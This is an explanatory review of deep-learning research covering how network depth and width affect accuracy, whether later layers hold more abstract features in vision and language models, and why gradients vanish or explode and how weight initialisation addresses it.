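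Wide Residual Networks also shows that depth matters up to a point. On CIFAR-10, with about 17 million weights, 22 layers gave an error of 4.38 per cent and 16 layers gave 4.56. With about 36 million weights, 28 layers gave 4.17 per cent and 40 layers gave 4.66. In both comparisons, the better network had between 20 and 30 layers. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network needed 102 million weights to match the error of a 50-layer network with 26 million, about 24 per cent. The two networks used different kinds of block, so depth may not fully explain the difference in size.

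*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports a similar limit for smaller networks. With 1.7 million weights, a 14-layer network that added ten corrections side by side in each block had an error of 6.42 per cent on CIFAR-10, and 110-layer networks had errors of 6.37 to 6.61 per cent. An eight-layer network with 23 corrections in each block had an error of 7.37 per cent.

These experiments are strong evidence that going from about twenty layers to a thousand mostly makes a network larger, and does so inefficiently. They are not evidence that two or three layers would be enough, since every network that performed comparably to the very deep ones had at least 14. They also don't show that wide networks lack a hierarchy. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) compared the representations inside networks of different widths and depths and found that layers at the same relative depth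 shared many features. The middle of a shallow network resembles the middle of a deep one, as if the deep network went through the same sequence in smaller steps. In networks that were large for their dataset, one dominant pattern also ran through many successive layers, which fits the idea that some layers change the representation little. Width and depth were not fully interchangeable, because wide and deep networks of similar accuracy differed in which classes and images they got right.

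### Classifying from small patches

The experiments above leave open whether a network needs to assemble parts into whole objects. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that could not do this. Their BagNets are 50-layer residual networks in which most of the filters that covered several neighbouring positions now cover only one, so each unit in the last convolutional layer responds to a small square of the 224-by-224-pixel image. The network scores every square for every class and averages the scores, ignoring where the squares are, so five separate wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle would.

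A BagNet using squares of 33 by 33 pixels had the right class among its five best guesses for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as for the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The squares that most influenced the guesses often showed incidental details. For example, BagNets recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people usually hold the fish up for the camera.

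Ordinary networks behave somewhat similarly. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that kept local texture but destroyed overall shape, and VGG-16, a 16-layer network, dropped only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent accuracy. The scrambling preserves statistics of a network's hidden activations, which may make the task easier for the network than for people. In another test, they masked patches of a photograph one by one and then all together. When the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, their separate effects on VGG-16 nearly added up to the joint effect, so the network was hardly combining distant parts. Deeper and more accurate networks combined them more.

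The BagNet result is the sceptical finding that conflicts most directly with the story of edges, parts and objects, because it shows that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs without representing how the parts of an object fit together. But BagNets keep the 50 layers of the original design and restrict only how much of the image each unit can see. Their features for fingers or beaks may still stay the same across changes of lighting and pose, and are still computed from the pixels through many intermediate features. BagNets are therefore evidence against whole-object features, but not against abstraction in the sense of constancy.

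Later work has revised the popular conclusion that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and measured how much networks and people relied on each. Convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape, and modern training methods and designs, including vision transformers, reduced this reliance considerably. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture. The finding that small regions provide most of the evidence has held up better than the claim about texture, though how far it applies depends on the network and the task. Even on ImageNet, an ordinary 50-layer residual network has the right class among its five best guesses for about 93 per cent of photographs, about five points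 more than the best BagNet. Relations between distant parts of the image may account for some of that difference.

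## Do later layers hold more abstract features?

Measurements inside trained networks can test some of these explanations, but different studies measure different things. An abstract feature, as defined earlier, stays the same across inputs that look very different. Some studies measure this invariance directly, by changing an input in a way that should not matter and recording how much a layer's values change. Others count the units that match human concepts such as "dog" or "wheel", or test how useful a layer is for tasks the network was not trained on. These three measures can give different results. For example, a unit that responds to red patches matches a human concept, but its output changes when the lighting changes.

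### Pictures that excite a unit

Plotting the weights of a first-layer unit as a picture shows what the unit responds to. In networks trained on photographs, these pictures nearly always show edges or blobs of colour. The weights of later units apply to features from earlier layers instead of pixels, so researchers look for the inputs that activate those units most.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, visualized what the filters respond to in an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each filter, they picked the nine strongest responses to a set of test photographs. For each response, they set every other value in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, down to the pixels. To reverse the pooling, they recorded where each pooled value had come from and put it back there. The result is a picture of the parts of the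 photograph that caused the response.

Filters in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 filters responded to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. Layer 4 had filters for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had filters for whole keyboards and for dogs in many poses. One filter in layer 5 shows why the reverse step is needed. The nine patches that excited it had little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it responded to grass in the background.

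In the same paper, Zeiler and Fergus tested invariance directly by shifting, enlarging and rotating five photographs and measuring how much each layer's values changed. Small changes to a photograph had a large effect on layer 1 and a much smaller one on layer 7. The network's final answer was stable when the object moved or changed size, but generally not when it rotated.

These results fit the view that features progress from edges to parts to objects, with two reservations. A unit's nine strongest responses show what activates it most, which may differ from how it responds to an ordinary photograph. Part of the invariance to shifts may also not be learned, because pooling produces some of it even in untrained networks.

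### Counting units that match human concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the units that detect recognisable concepts instead of judging units by eye. They assembled photographs in which people had marked the pixels belonging to more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they highlighted the places where its response was in its top 0.5 per cent. They then divided the area shared by the highlighted region and a concept by the total area the two covered. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the ratio for that concept was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since a highlighted region and a concept of equal size need to share only about 8 per cent of their pixels.

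They applied this to AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, which has five convolutional layers. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and the fifth had more detectors of objects and parts. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, trained VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, while those two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part.

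One of these units detected aeroplanes, although no training label mentioned them. The network relied on such units. For each kind of scene, Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units, and accuracy at telling that scene from all others fell to an average of 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Switching off the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

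The number of concepts that match single units is an imperfect measure of abstraction, because a layer can contain a concept that no single unit matches. In the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues replaced each of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a random mixture of all of them. Later layers could undo the mixing exactly, so the network could classify as well as before, but the number of concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. Adding normalisation layers also lowered the count, while accuracy went from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent.

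The number of detectors doesn't depend on depth alone. Bau and colleagues found the most in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and suggested that deeper designs allow more. But GoogLeNet, with 22 layers, had fewer than VGG-16, with 16. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer also produced many more detectors without adding layers.

In other comparisons, the last layers are not the best match to human perception. When people search a display, they find it harder to tell an object from a copy cut at its natural joints than from a copy cut elsewhere, so the natural cut must look like a smaller change to them. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* reports that the natural cut also changes the representation less in the intermediate layers of VGG-16, but changes it more from about the fourth of the network's five convolutional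 blocks onwards.

### Reading out a layer and reusing it

A linear probe is a classifier that computes only weighted sums of one layer's values. Researchers freeze the network, train the probe on a task and record its accuracy. High accuracy means the layer's values need almost no further processing to give the answer. Zeiler and Fergus trained such probes on two collections of photographs that the network had not been trained on, with 101 and 256 categories.

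| Layer read by the probe | Accuracy, 101 categories | Accuracy, 256 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Such a rise means that later layers hold information in a format that a linear classifier can use more easily, not that they hold more of it. In a plain network, each layer computes its values from the layer before, so it cannot contain any information about the photograph that the earlier layer lacked. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) found the same steady improvement on the network's own task and attributed it to the training objective. The last layer of a classifier is a linear classifier, so training pushes the layers below it towards values that a linear classifier can separate.

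A different test of usefulness gives nearly the opposite answer. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two sets of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first n layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top using the other set of classes. As a control, they repeated this with layers copied from a network trained on the same classes as the new layers.

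Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, but accuracy dropped from layer 3 on. In the control, copying layers 3 to 5 reduced accuracy even when the classes were the same, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and gradient descent could not find matching upper layers again. At layers 6 and 7 this problem mostly disappeared, and accuracy dropped because the features were specific to the original classes. By the last copied layer, accuracy had fallen by about 8 points, or about 25 when one set of classes was man-made things and the other natural things.

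Later layers therefore score better with a probe and worse in a transplant. A probe only computes weighted sums, so its score depends on how much of the processing the network has already done by that layer. In a transplant, new layers can do the remaining processing, but they can't recover information that the transplanted layer has discarded. Invariance has the same drawback, since a layer whose output doesn't depend on an object's position helps to name the object but not to pick it up.

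### Texture and shape

Invariance also depends on which changes we test. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks then had to choose one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for the 50-layer ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. AlexNet, the shallowest of the four networks, came closest to people.

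Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which makes texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right class among its five best guesses for about 93 per cent of ordinary photographs but only 16.4 per cent of repainted ones. Its last layers were evidently not invariant to a change that barely affects people's ability to recognise objects. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time.

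The BagNet results suggested that ordinary photographs can be classified without whole shapes, and training does not push a network to learn what the task does not require. Burgert and colleagues later found that such networks rely mostly on local shape. This changes the description of the bias, but two networks with the same 50 layers can still differ greatly in what their last layers ignore.

### Language models

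For a language model, invariance means giving similar values to different wordings of the same content, or to the same content in different languages. The early evidence comes from probes. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used them to study BERT, a 24-layer transformer trained mainly to fill in missing words. Each probe received only BERT's values for the words in question and predicted a label, such as whether a word is a noun or whether two phrases refer to the same person. The probe could draw on all layers, with a learned weight for each. Tenney and colleagues also measured how much the score improved as they made the layers available one by one.

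The information appeared in the order in which older language software had handled it: parts of speech, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom, then which phrases refer to the same thing. A 12-layer BERT showed roughly the same order at the same relative depths. But information about meaning was spread over nearly all the layers, and BERT often departed from the order on individual sentences. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", it first classified Toronto as a city, then changed this to a sports team after identifying Toronto as the thing being "smoked".

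The order may partly reflect difficulty more than abstraction, since 89 per cent of the part-of-speech labels were already right before the first layer. Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the network uses it. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), a follow-up on Dutch and multilingual versions, found that the layer weights fell again towards the end of the network.

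That fall is common. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the values from every layer of several language models, including Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT, on 32 tasks such as sorting and grouping texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores always overstates its advantage somewhat, but chance would not keep putting the best layer in the same region.

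Image transformers mostly behaved differently. In four of the five that Skean and colleagues tested, both usefulness and invariance rose all the way to the last layer. The exception was AIM, whose accuracy peaked in the middle. It learns by predicting the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word. They concluded that next-item prediction causes the peak in the middle, whether the data are words or images. This cannot be the full explanation, because BERT does not predict the next word and its best layers also came before the last. MAE, one of the other four image models, is also a special case, because what researchers call its last layer was in the middle of the network during training. It learns by rebuilding hidden patches with a separate decoder, which researchers discard afterwards.

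Intrinsic dimension, which can be measured without labels, gives similar results. A layer's intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways its values vary from one text to another, and it is far below the number of units. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found that it peaks partway through trained models, and that the peak is much lower for random text and absent in untrained models. Layers before the peak did poorly on probes for grammar and meaning and on transfer to other tasks, while layers from the peak onwards did fairly well.

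*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) compared the same quantity with brain scans. The layers with the highest dimension were also the best at predicting people's brain activity, with a correlation of 0.85. Layers after the peak shifted towards predicting the next word. The peak moved to different layers during training, so a layer's number alone does not determine where it occurs. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) reported a similar result for the visual areas of the brain. Two newer models predicted activity there best just after their last high-dimensional phase.

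### Features shared between languages

Most units in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so Network Dissection's method of counting units works badly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a replacement for part of each layer to produce nearly the same output using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Features learned under this constraint often have a recognisable meaning.

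*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested whether features are invariant to language, using paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, the score was the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph divided by the number active in either. If a paragraph activated 400 features in English and 400 in French, with 200 in common, the score would be 200/600, or one third. Unrelated paragraphs served as a baseline. Features at the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared much more. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese, which use different scripts.

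Lindsey and colleagues also checked that the model uses such features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When they suppressed these and activated the features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, but it covers only selected cases. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the replacement model they analyzed only approximates the original.

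### Why the peak moves

Much of the difference comes from what a network has to output. An image classifier outputs categories, which are already abstract, so its layers can become more abstract right up to the last one. A language model has to output a particular word in a particular language, so its last layers turn content back into wording. Bau and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that generates pictures of kitchens from random numbers. Of its 15 convolutional layers, the fifth matched the most objects and parts, and the layers near the output pixels matched fewer.

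In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derived part of this mathematically. Suppose the inputs are red and blue squares and circles. In any layer, subtracting the average values for red circles from those for red squares gives a direction for shape, and doing the same for blue shapes gives another. Yang and colleagues define abstraction as the cosine of the angle between these two directions. It is 1 if shape is represented in the same way whatever the colour, and 0 if the directions are perpendicular. The same score can be calculated for the raw inputs (αₓ) and for the outputs the network is trained to produce (α_y).

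For networks without activation functions, and with some symmetry assumptions, the score α of the last of L hidden layers at the end of training satisfies

arctanh α = (1/(L + 1)) · arctanh αₓ + (L/(L + 1)) · arctanh α_y,

where arctanh is a function that stretches the scale near 1. With αₓ = 0.2 and α_y = 0.8, one hidden layer reaches a score of 0.57 and eight reach 0.76. If we swap the two values, so that the target is less abstract than the input, one layer still gives 0.57 but eight give 0.29. Extra layers bring the representation closer to the target, and that makes it more abstract only if the target is.

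Small residual networks trained on rendered images of coloured shapes agreed with the theory. Their last layers became more abstract as Yang and colleagues added layers, and abstraction rose with each layer of an eight-layer network. It also rose through the layers of DINOv3, a large image transformer. But the formula predicts a steady change from the first layer of a network to the last, so it cannot produce a peak in the middle of a language model. Yang and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, applying a ReLU or an S-shaped activation function cannot raise a positive score and generally lowers it.

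### An experiment that would isolate depth

Comparing existing networks of different depths cannot show that depth causes the trend, because they also differ in size, training data and how well they learned. Removing layers from a single network has the same problem. Zeiler and Fergus retrained an eight-layer network without two of its middle layers, and its error rate with five guesses per photograph rose from 18.1 to 22.1 per cent. Without the two layers just before the output it was 22.4, and without all four it was 50.1. But the network missing all four layers also got 71 per cent of its training photographs wrong on the first guess, so its features might be less abstract only because it had learned so little.

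A controlled experiment would use rendered images, because the experimenter then knows the shape, colour, size, position and background in each one. It would train networks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers, once with the same width and once with the width adjusted to give every network the same number of weights. All of them would have residual connections and would train until they reached the same error, with many random starts. Each design would learn two tasks on the same images, naming the shape and reproducing the pixels. At every layer the experimenter would measure

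- invariance, as the change in the layer's values when only colour, size, position or background changes, relative to the change when the shape does
- match with concepts, both for single units and for random mixtures of them
- usefulness, with linear probes for properties that the network was not trained to report, tested on combinations it had never seen.

Untrained copies of each network would show how much of the result comes from the wiring alone. The possible causes predict different outcomes:

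| If the cause is … | then … |
|---|---|
| the number of layers since the input | layer 4 of an 8-layer network resembles layer 4 of a 16-layer one |
| the position between input and output | layer 4 of an 8-layer network resembles layer 8 of a 16-layer one |
| the number of weights | networks of equal size reach the same peak at any depth |
| the target | abstraction rises to the end for naming shapes and peaks earlier for reproducing pixels |

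More than one row could be true. Yang and colleagues came closest to this design, but they varied the depth of their networks while always using shape and colour as the target. The image networks whose layers matched at the same relative depth fit the second row. The two versions of BERT also fit it, but they differ in width as well as depth and learned from the same objective.

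## Gradients that shrink or grow from layer to layer

Before 2006, most deep networks did not learn well. The most widely held explanation is that the error signals backpropagation sends from the output down to the lower layers shrink or grow exponentially on the way. If they shrink, the lower layers hardly learn, and if they grow, the weights change erratically and training breaks down.

In the formula for a chain of single units, every layer after the first contributes one factor, its weight times the slope of its activation function. A sigmoid's slope is y(1 − y), where y is the unit's output, which makes the slope at most ¼. With weights of 1, ten layers multiply the error signal by at most (¼)¹⁰, which is less than one millionth. With weights of 6 and slopes still at ¼, each factor is 1.5, and fifty layers multiply the signal by more than 600 million. Researchers call these two cases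 vanishing and exploding gradients.

### Networks that have to remember

The analysis began with recurrent networks, whose depth equals the length of the sequence they read. In *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Hochreiter (1991) investigated why such networks took so long to learn to use an input from many steps earlier. The effect of a weight on the error depends on a product of slopes and other weights that shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the product is small, the weight hardly changes. If it is large, each update changes the weight so much that training misses the best value. In some runs, with part of the network held fixed, the weights grew until the computer could no longer store them.

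Gradients usually shrink, because researchers start with weights near zero. In Hochreiter's runs, the weights started with an average size of 0.1, and the average slope of the activation function was about 0.22. Each step along a path through the network therefore multiplied the gradient by about 0.022, leaving about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of it after ten steps. A network with many units has many paths, but their contributions have random signs and largely cancel.

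*Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient* (Hochreiter, 1998) showed that larger weights do not solve the problem, because they saturate the units. If a sigmoid unit's only input is 1, its sum equals its weight w. The factor it contributes to the gradient is 0.20 for w = 1, reaches its maximum of 0.22 near w = 1.5, and then falls to 0.07 for w = 4 and 0.0005 for w = 10. A bias can move the steep part of the curve to a different input, but not to all inputs at once. With w = 10 and a bias of −5, the factor is 2.5 for an input of ½ but only 0.07 for an input of 0 or 1.

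Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, found that when a recurrent network stores information robustly, its gradients shrink, which makes learning hard. Their simplest network is one tanh unit that feeds its output back to itself through a weight w. If w is greater than 1, the unit has two stable states, one positive and one negative, so it can store one bit by staying near one of them. With w = 1.25, its output in these states is about 0.71 or −0.71. Near either state, each step multiplies a small disturbance by 1.25 × (1 − 0.71²), or about 0.62, so noise dies away and the memory is robust. But an error signal travelling backwards shrinks by the same factor at each step, and only about 0.00007 of it is left after 20 steps. Near an output of zero the factor is 1.25, so error signals grow, but so does noise, which soon destroys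 the memory.

Bengio and colleagues proved that error signals vanish in any recurrent network that stores information robustly in stable states of this kind. They also tested gradient descent on small tasks, such as remembering one bit through a stretch of noise, and found that it failed more often as the sequences grew longer. Simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the weights instead of using gradients, did well on all the tasks, so good weights existed but gradient descent often failed to find them. Annealing took about ten times as long as the other methods.

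### The right size for the starting weights

Bengio and colleagues remarked that deep networks without recurrence might have a related problem. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a gradient that is consistently multiplied by 1.1 grows about 13,800-fold after a hundred steps, and one multiplied by 0.9 shrinks to 0.00003 of its original size. In an ordinary deep network, however, every layer has its own random weights. Manchev and Spratling (2022) point out in *On the biological plausibility of orthogonal initialisation for solving gradient instability* that one could argue the fluctuations should then cancel, but that this balance is hard to achieve in practice.

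Glorot and Bengio calculated when it holds. They assumed that the starting weights are independent with an average of zero, that the biases are zero, and that the activation function has slope 1 near zero, as tanh does. Let Var(W) be the variance of the weights in a layer, which is their average square. A unit adds up n_in products of a weight w and an input h, so the variance of its sum is

Var(sum) = n_in · Var(W) · Var(h).

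On the way back, a unit's error signal δ is a weighted sum of the error signals of the n_out units it feeds, so

Var(δ below) = n_out · Var(W) · Var(δ above).

Researchers commonly drew the starting weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. A uniform distribution between −a and a has variance a²/3, so Var(W) was 1/(3n). In a network with n units in every layer, n · Var(W) = 1/3, so the variance of the error signal falls threefold at each layer. The signal's typical size, the square root of its variance, falls by a factor of 1.73 per layer, or 243 over ten layers.

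Keeping the signals constant on the way up requires n_in · Var(W) = 1, and keeping them constant on the way back requires n_out · Var(W) = 1. Both conditions hold only if neighbouring layers have the same width. Glorot and Bengio chose a compromise,

Var(W) = 2 / (n_in + n_out).

For layers of 1,000 units, the fix is just to make the starting weights 1.73 times as large, which widens their range from ±0.032 to ±0.055.

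ReLU needs a different rule, because its slope is not 1 around zero. At the start of training, about half the units in a layer receive a negative sum and have slope 0, and the rest have slope 1. This halves the variance of the error signal at every layer, so the condition becomes ½ · n · Var(W) = 1, or Var(W) = 2/n. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived an initialisation for ReLU along these lines and used it to train extremely deep networks directly from random weights. Over 30 layers, weights with variance 1/n instead of 2/n shrink the typical error signal about 33,000 times.

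### Glorot and Bengio's experiments

Glorot and Bengio trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units on four sets of small images. The images in Shapeset, which they generated themselves, show one or two triangles, parallelograms or ellipses, and the network has to identify which shapes are present, with nine possible answers. They could generate unlimited new images, so a shortage of examples does not explain a high error on Shapeset. The other three sets were the MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet with ten classes. Besides sigmoid and tanh, they tried softsign, x/(1 + |x|), which has the same range as tanh but flattens out much more slowly. They chose the step size separately for each network. The test errors with five hidden layers were as follows.

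| Activation function | Starting weights | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | old | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% | 70.66% |
| Tanh | old | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.90% | 70.58% |
| Tanh | new | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% | 68.57% |
| Softsign | old | 16.27% | 1.64% | 55.78% | 69.14% |
| Softsign | new | 16.06% | 1.72% | 53.80% | 68.13% |

On Shapeset, the sigmoid network did little better than guessing, which would give an error of about 89 per cent if the nine answers were equally common. The new starting weights cut the tanh network's error on Shapeset by more than 40 per cent, but by only three percentage points or less on the other three datasets.

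The softsign results count against a simple version of the explanation. Softsign also has slope 1 at zero, so the calculation predicts the same threefold fall in variance with the old weights. Yet on Shapeset, softsign with the old weights did almost as well as tanh with the new ones. A weak error signal at the start of training is evidently not enough to make a network of this depth perform badly. Depth itself wasn't the problem either, since every design except the sigmoid did best on Shapeset with five hidden layers, the most that Glorot and Bengio tried.

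### Saturation

The behavior of the units during training explains the differences better. In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the outputs of the top hidden layer fell almost to 0 very early in training, stayed there until about the hundredth pass through the data, and then slowly recovered. With five hidden layers, they never recovered.

Glorot and Bengio offered a hypothesis about the cause. At the start of training, the lower layers compute random functions of the image that are of little use for naming the shapes. The output layer quickly learns to rely on its biases, which encode how common each answer is, and the signal from the top hidden layer only adds noise. Gradient descent therefore pushes that signal towards zero. Tanh and softsign are steepest at an output of 0, so error signals still pass through them. A sigmoid's output approaches 0 only at the flat end of its curve.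 Its slope is about 0.01 at an output of 0.01, compared with 0.25 at most, so the top layer blocks the error signals that the lower layers need to become useful. The hypothesis fits the finding that sigmoid networks did not get stuck in this way after layer-wise pre-training, because their lower layers already computed something useful.

Tanh networks with the old weights saturated in a different order, starting with the first hidden layer and moving up one layer at a time. Glorot and Bengio could not explain why. By the end of training, many tanh units had outputs at the extremes of −1 and 1. Softsign units mostly had outputs around ±0.6 to ±0.8, where the function curves but is not yet flat.

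### Why the weight gradients did not shrink

A weight's slope is the error signal of the unit above multiplied by the output of the unit below. With the old initial weights, outputs shrink on the way up and error signals shrink on the way down, so their differences between layers offset each other. In a network with six equally wide layers of weights, the inputs to the second layer have passed through one layer and its error signals through four. The inputs to the fifth layer have passed through four layers and its error signals through one. Each pass cuts the variance to a third, so the variance of the slope falls by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in both layers.

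Glorot and Bengio were surprised to see this in their tanh networks, before they had the formula. At the start of training, the error signals got smaller towards the input, but the weight gradients were about the same size in every layer. They were small everywhere, and smaller in deeper networks. Once training began, the decline in the error signals reversed very quickly, and the weight gradients became larger in the lower layers than in the upper ones, especially with the old starting weights. This is the opposite of the usual description, in which the lower layers get the smallest gradients.

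Sigmoid networks are closer to that description. At each layer, a slope of ¼ divides the variance of the error signal by 16, and the old weights divide it by another 3. The typical error signal therefore shrinks by a factor of about 2,300 from the fifth hidden layer to the first. The weight gradients shrink with it, because the outputs start near ½ in every layer rather than shrinking toward the top of the network, which would offset the decline.

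### Chance fluctuations and the role of width

Glorot and Bengio's rule keeps the error signal constant only on average. In any particular network, each layer makes the signal a little larger or smaller by chance, and these changes multiply. Sussillo and Abbott (2014), in *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks*, studied the logarithm of the signal's size, which turns the multiplications into additions, so the logarithm takes a random step at each layer. If the starting weights are the right size, upward and downward steps balance, and the logarithm typically drifts from its starting value by an amount that grows only with the square root of the depth.

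Each step is smaller in a wider layer, because a sum over many units fluctuates less. By Sussillo and Abbott's formula for ReLU, 200 layers of 100 units typically make the error signal about five times larger or smaller. With 1,000 units per layer, the factor is about 1.7. Weights with variance 1/n instead of 2/n would shrink the error signal by a factor of about 10³⁰ over the same 200 layers. For layers of ordinary width, the scale of the weights therefore matters far more than the remaining fluctuations.

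Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, proved a related result for fully connected ReLU networks at the start of training. The spread of the gradients grows exponentially with the sum of 1/n over all hidden layers, where n is the layer's width. The sum is 0.05 for fifty layers of 1,000 units and 5 for fifty layers of 10 units. One layer of two units adds as much as 500 layers of 1,000. Hanin suggested that early training is very slow when this sum is large, and compared the sum with the number of passes through the data that networks needed to reach 20 per cent accuracy. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, found that the ratio of depth to width plays the same role for a broad range of activation functions, and that a somewhat simplified form of the vanishing and exploding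 gradient problem occurs if and only if this ratio is large. The ratio was 0.005 in Glorot and Bengio's deepest networks, so chance fluctuations cannot have held them back.

### Keeping every direction alive

An error signal is a list of numbers, one per unit. A layer can preserve the average squared length of these signals while destroying most of the information in them. If a layer stretched one of 100 perpendicular directions tenfold and shrank the other 99 to zero, random signals would keep the same squared length on average, since 10² / 100 = 1, but the layers below would receive information about only one kind of error. The factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks perpendicular directions are its singular values.

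In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) calculated the singular values of products of random matrices, each scaled to preserve a vector's length on average. As they multiplied more matrices together, most of the singular values became vanishingly small and a few became very large. They proposed starting training with random orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect a signal. The singular values of an orthogonal matrix, and of any product of orthogonal matrices, are all 1. They called the general aim dynamical isometry, meaning that the whole network stretches nearly every direction by about the same amount.

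They tested the idea on MNIST with networks of up to 100 layers that had no activation functions, choosing the best step size for each depth. Training took more steps as depth increased when the initial weights were ordinary random values of the right scale, but the number of steps stayed constant when the weights were orthogonal. The results with orthogonal weights were indistinguishable from those of layer-wise pre-training. This suggests one reason why pre-training helped, but it applies only when the main patterns of variation in the inputs are also the ones that matter for the task, as happens to be true of the digits.

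The experiment isolates the training problem but does not show what happens in networks with activation functions. For a tanh network of 100 layers, Saxe and colleagues found that orthogonal weights keep the singular values in a good range if a scale factor on the weights is close to 1, where the amplification by the weights balances the flattening by tanh. They also noted that at depths of about six layers, typical of large applications at the time, orthogonal weights reduced training time only modestly. The benefit grows with depth, so, like the random walk, it is more relevant to hundred-layer networks than to the failures before 2006.

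Gradient descent can also make weight matrices orthogonal. Before the main training, Manchev and Spratling used it to reduce the distance between each layer's weight matrix times its transpose and the identity matrix. In 10,000 trials with random 100-by-100 matrices, the method always succeeded, after about 23 steps on average.

### Would larger steps help?

A larger step size would make up for small gradients if the gradients had shrunk equally in every layer. In his thesis, Hochreiter trained a small recurrent network to remember the first of eleven symbols, and raising the step size from 1 to 10 cut the number of training sequences needed from 50,000 to 5,000.

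The shrinking is usually uneven, though. In a recurrent network, each weight's slope adds up contributions from recent and distant inputs. A larger step multiplies both, so recent inputs still dominate. Hochreiter demonstrated this problem in 1998 with a harder task, in which a network trained by an ordinary gradient method had to predict every symbol of a sequence whose last symbol repeats the first. The delay is the number of steps between those two symbols.

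| Delay | Step size | Successful runs | Training sequences until success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 78% | 1,043,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 56% | 892,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 22% | 254,000 |
| 10 | 1 to 10 | 0% | no success after 5,000,000 |

With larger step sizes, fewer runs succeeded, though the successful ones were faster. At a delay of ten, no step size worked. A long short-term memory network, a recurrent network with special units that pass error signals back unchanged, succeeded in every run at a delay of 100, after about 5,000 sequences.

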